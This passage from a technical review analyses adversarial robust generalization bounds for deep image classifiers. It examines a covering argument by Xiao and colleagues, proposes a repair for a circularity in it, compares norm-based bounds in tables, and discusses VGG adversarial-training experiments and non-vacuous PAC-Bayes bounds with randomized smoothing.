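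We can now run the ordinary induction. Take one list for each layer, with N₁, …, N_L members, and form a network's representative by choosing one matrix from each list. The lemma on intermediate adversarial examples lets us compare the two robust losses at inputs that both networks receive, so the error recursion starts from Δ₁ = 0, as it does without an adversary. The log-sizes add:

ln N(H̃, ζ) ≤ ln N₁ + ln N₂ + ⋯ + ln N_L

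The ordinary version has a supremum over the weights of the earlier layers. That supremum is unnecessary here because each family already contains all the features those weights can produce.

Suppose the loss changes by at most ρ times as much as the network's output, and no layer has more than m inputs or outputs. If we divide the permitted error among the layers as Bartlett and colleagues do, and ignore the rounding up, we get

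ln N(H̃, ζ) ≤ (ρB̃ · Π ρᵢsᵢ / ζ)² · (Σ (aᵢ/sᵢ)^{2/3})³ · ln(2m²)

(*Bridging the Gap* prints this estimate without the squares. It also lacks a factor of n, because B̃ limits the length of one example, while the distance in the paper adds up the errors on all n. The factor cancels here because the empirical distance is an average. The paper's own sum over the layers needs the squares, and so does its final theorem.)

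### The theorem

Dudley's integral turns this estimate into a bound on the robust Rademacher complexity. Xiao and colleagues conclude that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

robust generalization gap ≤ Õ( (ρB̃/√n) · Π ρᵢsᵢ · (Σ (aᵢ/sᵢ)^{2/3})^{3/2} + √(ln(1/δ)/n) )

for any loss with values in [0, 1]. With the ramp loss for several classes, ρ is 2/γ. The perturbation sets can have any shape, as long as they contain worst-case inputs and B̃ is finite, so the theorem also applies to an adversary that rotates images.

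This bound differs from the ordinary one only in replacing B, the largest length of an unperturbed input, with B̃. For CIFAR-10 images and the usual colour changes, this adds only the 3% calculated earlier. Xiao and colleagues infer that the complexity of standard and robust generalization is "nearly identical", and that the dependence on width and dimension falls from at least √m or √d to ln(dm).

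Both statements need qualification. For cube perturbations, B̃ can be as large as B + ε√d, so the bound still depends on the dimension, although not through a separate factor. How much this matters depends on the scale of the inputs. If we rescale the images to have length at most 1 and choose ε = 0.1, B̃ can reach 6.5, and the robust bound is more than six times the ordinary one. Yin and colleagues' lower bound contains the same ε√d, so a better proof could not remove it. The bound can also depend on the width through the norms aᵢ.

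The theorem shows only that the upper bounds on the two complexities are nearly identical. If both bounds are far above the true values, the complexities themselves could still differ considerably.

### The order of the choices

The definition of a uniform cover takes an X and a W and gives a W' that is accurate on that X. In the proof, the columns of X are intermediate adversarial examples, each a worst-case input for either the network or its representative. The argument as printed is therefore circular, because X depends on W', which can be chosen only after X is fixed.

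This is our reading of the proof, and there seems to be no published correction. The version in the conference proceedings is a two-page abstract that refers to the June 2024 full version for the proofs. The proceedings page for Xiao and colleagues' paper lists no erratum.

Some uniform covers do not cover the robust losses, so the circularity is more than a matter of wording. The earlier example has a single training input with 100 coordinates, all equal to 1, with label +1 and Euclidean perturbations of radius 0.5. The permitted weight vectors w are those whose entries have absolute values adding up to at most 1. Suppose the list contains every vector with a single nonzero entry t, where t comes from a fine grid between −1 and 1.

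This list satisfies the definition. For any w and any perturbed input x', the absolute value of w·x' is at most that of the largest coordinate of x'. So w·x' equals t times that coordinate for some t between −1 and 1, and rounding t to the nearest grid value changes the product by at most ζ. For ζ = 0.01, the list needs 150 values of t for each coordinate, or 15,000 vectors in total.

But an adversary who knows t and its position can put the whole perturbation on that coordinate. Every vector in the list therefore has a robust margin of at most 0.5. The weight vector with 100 entries of 1/100 has a robust margin of 0.95, which differs from every robust margin in the list by at least 0.45. A finer grid doesn't reduce this difference. With the hinge loss, the robust loss is 0.05 for this weight vector and at least 0.5 for every vector in the list.

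So under the definition as printed, a uniform cover does not always give a cover of the robust losses. The proof needs an additional property that the list from Maurey's lemma has and the list in this example lacks.

### Choosing the representative by its weights

That property is that some member of the list is close to W itself. Apply Maurey's lemma to W instead of WX. The corner points are now the matrices with a single nonzero entry, a or −a, which have Frobenius norm a. The lemma gives an average W' of k draws with

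‖W − W'‖ ≤ a/√k

in Frobenius norm. If we take k = ⌈a²b²/ζ²⌉, the right-hand side is at most ζ/b. Multiplying by X, we get

‖(W − W')X‖ ≤ ‖W − W'‖ · ‖X‖ ≤ (ζ/b) · b = ζ

for every X of norm at most b. This includes an X that depends on W', because we chose W' without looking at any input. The proof can now choose the representative of each layer from W alone, then find the intermediate adversarial examples for the two networks, and then compare the networks there.

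There are still at most (2dm)^k ways to choose the k corner points, so the log-size is still at most ⌈a²b²/ζ²⌉ · ln(2dm). The cover is the same list of sparse matrices, and only the rule for choosing from it is different.

In the example with 100 coordinates, Maurey's lemma with k = 25 guarantees a member within 0.2 of w. An average of 25 different coordinates is at distance 0.17 and has a robust margin of 0.9. An average of 25 copies of the first coordinate is at distance 0.995, so it fails the new rule, even though its output is exactly right at w's worst-case input. The rule also separates networks A and B, which shared a leaf at every resolution in the tree construction. Their first-layer matrices are √2 apart, so they can't have the same representative once the resolution for the weights is finer than about 0.7.

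The families 𝒳ᵢ contain only the features that permitted weights can produce, but a sparse matrix from the list may exceed the spectral limit. For example, if all k draws pick the same entry, the matrix has a single nonzero entry a, so its spectral norm is a. We can fix this by replacing each matrix on the list with a permitted one within ζ/b of it, and dropping the matrix if there is none. A permitted W is then within 2ζ/b of its representative. To get back to ζ/b, we halve the resolution at the start, which multiplies the log-size by four and the final bound by two. The Õ in the theorem hides such constants, so the theorem holds as stated.

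After this repair, the uniform cover is a cover of the weights. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, by Xiao and colleagues, counts a similar cover with the volume estimate. Counting with Maurey's lemma instead and tracking the errors with spectral norms gives the COLT bound. The journal paper appeared two years after the COLT paper but does not cite it.

Mousavi-Hosseini, Javanmard and Erdogdu (2025), in *Robust Feature Learning for Multi-Index Models in High Dimensions*, already use a cover of the weights from Maurey's lemma to cover the robust losses of two-layer networks. They study regression problems in which the expected label depends on the input only through a few unknown directions. The first layer learns these directions with an ordinary loss, and only the second layer trains on the robust loss. They show that the number of extra examples needed for robustness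 does not depend on the input dimension if the perturbations are Euclidean and the label and the input's components along these directions are independent of the rest of the input.

The repair also allows the reference matrices Mᵢ, which appear in the ordinary theorem but not in the COLT theorem. We can cover Wᵢ − Mᵢ and add Mᵢ to every member of the list, because Mᵢ cancels in the difference between Wᵢ and its representative.

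The repaired cover is accurate at every input of length at most B̃, not only at perturbed training inputs. Deng and colleagues list Bartlett and colleagues' cover as holding only on the training points, with size of order exp(c/ζ²) for some constant c. For the entrywise 1-norm, the repaired cover has size of the same order and holds on the whole ball. This is consistent with Deng and colleagues' lower bound for covers that hold on the whole ball, which grows like a power of 1/ζ, since exp(c/ζ²) exceeds every such power once ζ is small enough. Deng and colleagues point out that these covers are also useful when the training examples depend on each other or when the test data come from a different distribution.

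### The 1-norm and the (2,1)-norm

Xiao and colleagues say their bound matches the best known bound for the ordinary loss. It matches the first version of Bartlett and colleagues' theorem, which uses the entrywise 1-norm. The later version of the theorem uses the (2,1)-norm, which can be smaller by a factor of up to the square root of the layer's input width. If the norms differ by this factor in every layer, the bound with the 1-norm is larger by the same factor.

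The example with 100 coordinates shows where the factor comes from. Suppose we want to approximate the output of w to within 0.1 on the unperturbed input. The corner points for a single fixed input have length 1, so Maurey's lemma requires 100 draws. The repaired cover uses the length of the whole perturbed input, which can reach 10.5, so the lemma requires 11,025 draws. The first version of the ordinary theorem requires nearly as many, 10,000, because it replaces the length of the longest corner point with the norm of the whole input matrix. Compared with that version, the repair seems to add almost nothing. The later version avoids the extra draws by fitting the corner points to the data, which a uniform cover cannot do.

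No other list of weight matrices chosen without the data would give the (2,1) version. Consider the matrices whose rows are all zero except the first. Their (2,1)-norm is just the length of the first row, so the matrices with (2,1)-norm at most a include a full Euclidean ball of radius a in d dimensions. To have a list member within ζ/b of every point in this ball, we need at least (ab/ζ)^d members, and the log-size is at least

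d · ln(ab/ζ)

For a layer with 3,072 inputs and 1,000 units, at ab/ζ = 2, this is about 2,130. The cover fitted to one input matrix has log-size 4 × ln(2 × 3072 × 1000), or about 63. Measuring W − W' in the spectral norm doesn't help, because the spectral norm of a matrix with one nonzero row equals its Frobenius norm. The entrywise 1-norm avoids the problem because, among matrices with one nonzero row, the largest Euclidean ball that fits inside the 1-norm ball has radius only a/√d.

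The obstacle comes from matrices whose rows have very different lengths, and we can do better when the lengths are similar. The cover from the 2019 paper on all-layer margins, whose log-size is 36·m·r²·ln(9m)/ζ², also approximates the weight matrix to within spectral distance ζ. The error recursion only needs the spectral distance between W and W', so we can use this cover in place of Maurey's. In the final bound, 6√m·rᵢ then replaces aᵢ, apart from logarithms. If all m rows of a matrix have the same length, √m times its Frobenius norm is exactly its (2,1)-norm. For such layers, our combination of the cover and the recursion gives a robust bound that matches the later version of Bartlett and colleagues' theorem up to constants and logarithms.

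How the covers compare depends on the network. Take again ten layers of width 1,000, each with 100 singular values equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. If each matrix is diagonal, with 100 ones and 900 zeros, its entrywise 1-norm is 100. A dense matrix with every entry equal to 1/100 or −1/100 can have the same singular values, but its entrywise 1-norm is 10,000. The table shows the factor that multiplies B̃ · Π sᵢ/√n in each bound, without constants and without the logarithms of m and n:

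| Loss and cover | Diagonal layers | Dense layers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss, (2,1)-norm, fitted to the data | 3,200 | 10,000 |
| Robust loss, entrywise 1-norm, Maurey's lemma | 3,200 | 316,000 |
| Robust loss, Frobenius norm, all-layer margin cover | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Robust loss, spectral norm, volume estimate | 4,800 | 4,800 |

For the dense layers, the COLT bound is about 66 times larger than the bound from the volume estimate, although the volume estimate has an explicit factor of m and the COLT bound does not. For the diagonal layers, the COLT bound is the smallest of the three robust bounds, but not by much. No matrix with these singular values could give a smaller COLT bound, because the entrywise 1-norm is never less than the sum of the singular values. So the COLT theorem improves on the earlier robust bounds only for some networks, mainly those whose weight matrices have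 a few large entries. Since all three robust covers are lists of matrices close to W, a proof can use a different cover for each layer.

The (2,1) version may still hold for the robust loss in general. It does hold for a linear classifier with Euclidean perturbations. The weight matrix has a single row, so its (2,1)-norm is the Euclidean length of the weights, and the exact solution bounds the robust complexity by that length times (B + ε)/√n, with no factor of √d. As we saw, a cover that must be accurate on the whole ball cannot prove this. The question appears to be open for deeper networks. A proof would need either a cover that ignores differences between networks that don't affect the robust loss, or a method that doesn't use covers.

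## What the bounds say about trained networks

No single robust bound is the smallest for every network. For deep networks of realistic size, all the norm-based bounds exceed 1, the largest value of the loss, so they guarantee nothing about a particular trained network. The measurements only weakly support using these bounds to explain why adversarially trained networks generalize poorly, though some researchers still do so.

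### The size factors for ten layers of width 1,024

Our example network has ten layers, each a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix with spectral norm 1. Every bound is the largest input length times a size factor, divided by γ√n, where γ is the margin. The table gives the size factor, which we calculated ourselves, leaving out constants and further logarithms. One row comes from *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Xiao, Sun and Luo, 2023), whose proof adds noise to the weights instead of covering them. Its size factor is L√m·√(Σ Fᵢ²/sᵢ²), where Fᵢ is the Frobenius norm of layer i and sᵢ is its spectral norm.

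| Bound | One nonzero entry per layer | Identity layers | Orthogonal layers with entries ±1/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss, (2,1)-norm | 32 | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| Robust loss, entrywise 1-norm | 32 | 32,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Robust loss, PAC-Bayes | 1,000 | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| Robust loss, enlarged data | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Robust loss, weight cover | 4,900 | 4,900 | 4,900 |

The factor for the weight cover, m√(L ln L), is the same for all three networks. The 1-norm bound is smaller than this if the ratio of the entrywise 1-norm to the spectral norm is below about 155 in every layer, and larger if the ratio is above that in every layer.

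The last row uses our variation of the weight cover, which uses spectral norms. The published theorem uses Frobenius norms, which are 32 for orthogonal layers. The product of these norms over ten layers is about 10¹⁵, and it multiplies the factor of 4,900.

With 50,000 training examples, the weight cover can't give a useful bound, whatever the weights are. If the inputs have length at most B, the margin of this network is at most √2·B. Even with that margin on every example, the bound is at least 4,900/√(2 × 50,000), or about 15. Bringing it down to 1 would take about 12 million examples, and the missing constants would raise that number.

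The more promising factor of 32 comes from a network with one nonzero entry per layer, which passes on only a single pixel, so its margin is at most 1 if pixel values lie between 0 and 1. An image with a root-mean-square pixel value of 0.5 has length 16, so the bound is at least 32 × 16/√50,000, or about 2.3.

### The VGG experiments

In *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, Xiao and colleagues compare their bound with the behaviour of 88 trained networks. The networks are VGG convolutional image classifiers with 11 to 19 layers. The training images come from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and CIFAR-100, which has 100.

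The adversary may change each colour value by up to 8/255. To approximate the worst-case input, the experiments use projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the input in a direction that increases the loss and returns it to the perturbation set if it leaves. The attack takes 20 steps during training and 40 during testing. For VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, the results were:

| Training | Images | Training error | Test error | Gap (points) |
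|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Unperturbed | 0% | 10.45% | 10.45 |
| Ordinary | Attacked | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Adversarial | Unperturbed | 0% | 26.34% | 26.34 |
| Adversarial | Attacked | 0.02% | 58.92% | 58.90 |

The zero in the second row reflects a network that fails on every attacked image, in training and in testing.

Xiao and colleagues multiplied the Frobenius norms of each network's layers and divided the product by γ, the 5th percentile of the margins on the training set. For adversarially trained networks, they computed the margins on attacked images. This ratio was consistently larger after adversarial training. The bounds exceed 10⁹ on CIFAR-10, which Xiao and colleagues call the main limitation of their paper.

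The CIFAR-100 results show the same difference in norms, but the networks performed poorly. With all 50,000 training images, VGG-16 reached 63% accuracy after ordinary training and 19% robust accuracy after adversarial training. Xiao and colleagues consider this training set too small for VGG networks, which makes trends in the norms hard to analyze.

### Do the bounds explain the gaps?

Xiao and colleagues treat each gap as roughly proportional to C·W, where W is the product of the norms divided by the margin, and C contains everything that doesn't depend on training, such as width, depth and ε. They attribute the rise from 10.45 to 26.34 points to the larger W after adversarial training, and the further rise to 58.90 to the larger C for the robust loss.

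Upper bounds this loose cannot establish causes. No gap can exceed 1, so bounds of 10⁹ and 10¹² on two gaps don't show which gap is larger. The explanation therefore depends on assuming that the gaps grow with the bounds, which we can check against the paper's numbers.

C comes from the layer-peeling bound of Golowich and colleagues for the ordinary loss and from the weight cover for the robust loss. The robust C is larger by a factor of about m√(ln L). Since L is 19 and m, which includes the input dimension, is at least 3,072, this factor is more than 5,000. The corresponding gaps, 58.90 and 26.34, differ by a factor of 2.2.

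Most of this difference in C comes from the choice of proof. If we use the weight cover for both losses, only the length of the inputs changes. For images with a root-mean-square pixel value of 0.5, the attack adds at most (8/255)/0.5, or about 6%, to that length. The earlier figure of 3% used the longest possible image. A 6% increase in the bound is far too small to explain a gap that more than doubles.

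The 2023 PAC-Bayes paper by Xiao and colleagues similarly attributes the extra factors in robust bounds "solely" to mathematical issues. It suggests differences in the weights and margins are the more likely explanation. The margin could matter even for a single network, since the attack lowers it. But the VGG experiments can't show this effect because they use the margin on attacked images to explain both gaps of the adversarially trained network.

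The evidence for weight norms is better, though still only a correlation. In the plots, VGG-19's norm products are more than a thousand times those of VGG-11, but their robust gaps are similar. Xiao and colleagues note that larger networks have larger norm products, so they compare the two training methods within each architecture.

The experiments also vary the weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. Adding weight decay reduced both the norm product and the robust gap for VGG-16 and VGG-19. The two quantities are far from proportional, though. The norm products plotted for VGG-16 differ by a factor of roughly a thousand, while the gaps stay between about 0.58 and 0.70.

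Stronger weight decay can shrink the gap between training and test error by preventing the network from learning, so a smaller gap is not always an improvement. With weight decay set to 9 × 10⁻³, training and test error both reached 90%, the error of a random guess among ten classes, and the gap disappeared.

Xiao and colleagues suggest that networks with small norms may be unable to fit adversarial examples, so adversarial training has to increase the norms. In the weight-decay experiments, the smallest norm value they report after adversarial training was 6.0 × 10¹², about three times the 1.9 × 10¹² after ordinary training. This agrees with their hypothesis, but they say validating it would require larger-scale experiments.

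### What changes the robust gap in practice

The robust gap depends heavily on when training stops. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows this for ResNet-18, another image classifier, on CIFAR-10. Robust test accuracy rises sharply when the learning rate first drops, at epoch 100, and then falls as training continues, a decline called robust overfitting. The VGG networks trained for another 100 epochs after their first drop in the learning rate, so the gap of 58.90 points may be partly due to the long training.

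*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compares ε = 2/255, 4/255, 6/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and finds that robust overfitting is more severe at larger ε. In the bounds, ε directly affects only the length of the inputs, and by the calculation above, going from 2/255 to 8/255 increases that length by less than 5%. The norms could explain the rest only by changing during training.

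Networks trained with better methods have a smaller gap than the VGG networks. Xiao and colleagues cite methods from 2020 and 2021 with about 80% robust training accuracy and 60% robust test accuracy, a gap of about 20 points. *VanillaBench* (2026) lists robust test accuracies between 27% and 64% for adversarially robust CIFAR-10 models at ε = 8/255. These figures only give an upper limit on the gap, which is 36 points for a model with 64% robust test accuracy.

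The measured gaps also depend on the attack. VanillaBench uses AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) also uses AutoAttack for test accuracy, but measures the gap with ten steps of PGD. These attacks are not guaranteed to find the worst-case input, so the measured errors are lower bounds on the true robust errors. The gap is the difference between two such lower bounds, so it may be too large or too small. For instance, if a stronger attack adds 5 points to the test error and 8 to the training error, the gap shrinks by 3.

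### Robust bounds below 1

A bound is called vacuous if it is no better than the trivial limit of 1. Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues (2024) obtain bounds below 1 in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks* by changing the network as well as the proof. They draw the network's weights at random from a distribution Q and bound the average robust error over those draws.

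The method also uses randomized smoothing, which runs the network on many copies of the input with random noise added and returns the most frequent answer. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the network returns one class with probability p > ½, no perturbation with Euclidean length below σ·Φ⁻¹(p) can change the answer. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, this bound is 0.64.

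A substitute loss avoids the inner maximum. It is 0 on an example if the answer is correct and safe up to the adversary's radius R, and 1 otherwise. It is never smaller than the robust loss, so an upper bound on it also bounds the loss under any attack within that radius.

A PAC-Bayes theorem then limits the substitute loss on new data. Let q be its average on the n training examples and Q₀ a distribution over weights chosen without those examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the robust test error is at most the largest p that satisfies

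q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ (KL(Q‖Q₀) + ln(2√n/δ))/n

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖Q₀) measures how far training has moved the distribution from Q₀. With our own illustrative values of q = 0.5, n = 15,000, δ = 0.01 and KL(Q‖Q₀) = 140, the bound is about 0.57.

The product of the layer norms doesn't appear in the bound. If both distributions are Gaussian with the same variance σ_w² for every weight, the KL divergence between them is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ_w². A network with millions of weights can therefore have a small bound if training moves the weights only a short distance from the mean of Q₀.

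Mustafa and colleagues tested this on a network with about 4.8 million weights for the MNIST digits and one with about 41 million for CIFAR-10. The bounds, which hold with probability at least 97%, were below 1 on both datasets. They were only slightly above the certified error, the share of separate test images not certified as correctly classified up to R. For CIFAR-10, training and computing the certificates took about 30 hours on eight A100 processors.

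The choice of Q₀ was crucial. The CIFAR-10 experiment used 70% of the training images to learn the mean of Q₀, and the other 30% to learn Q and compute the bound. When Q₀ was chosen without any data, the final network did no better than guessing.

This makes the small bound less surprising. If we trained a network on the first 35,000 images and measured its certified error on the other 15,000, Hoeffding's inequality would limit the true certified error to at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured one, with 99% probability. This test also gives a bound below 1, but doesn't explain why the network generalizes. The advantage of the PAC-Bayes method is that training can also use the last 15,000 images.

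The guarantee also covers a different adversary from the one in the VGG experiments. To certify an image, the method runs the network on 10,000 noisy copies of it. We calculate that for σ = 0.5 the certified radius is at most about 1.6, even if the network gives the same answer on every copy. This is too small to cover every change of up to 8/255 per colour value, which requires a Euclidean ball of radius at least 1.74. For σ = 0.25 the limit is about 0.8, which is consistent with the finding that the bounds collapse once R reaches 0.7.

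An earlier paper, *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness* (2021), computed bounds for majority votes of classifiers on pairs of classes from Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. Its experiments used 100 perturbations per image. According to Mustafa and colleagues, this method bounds a quantity lower than the adversarial loss, and the difference is very hard to estimate. They conclude that the method gives no guarantee on the robust test error.
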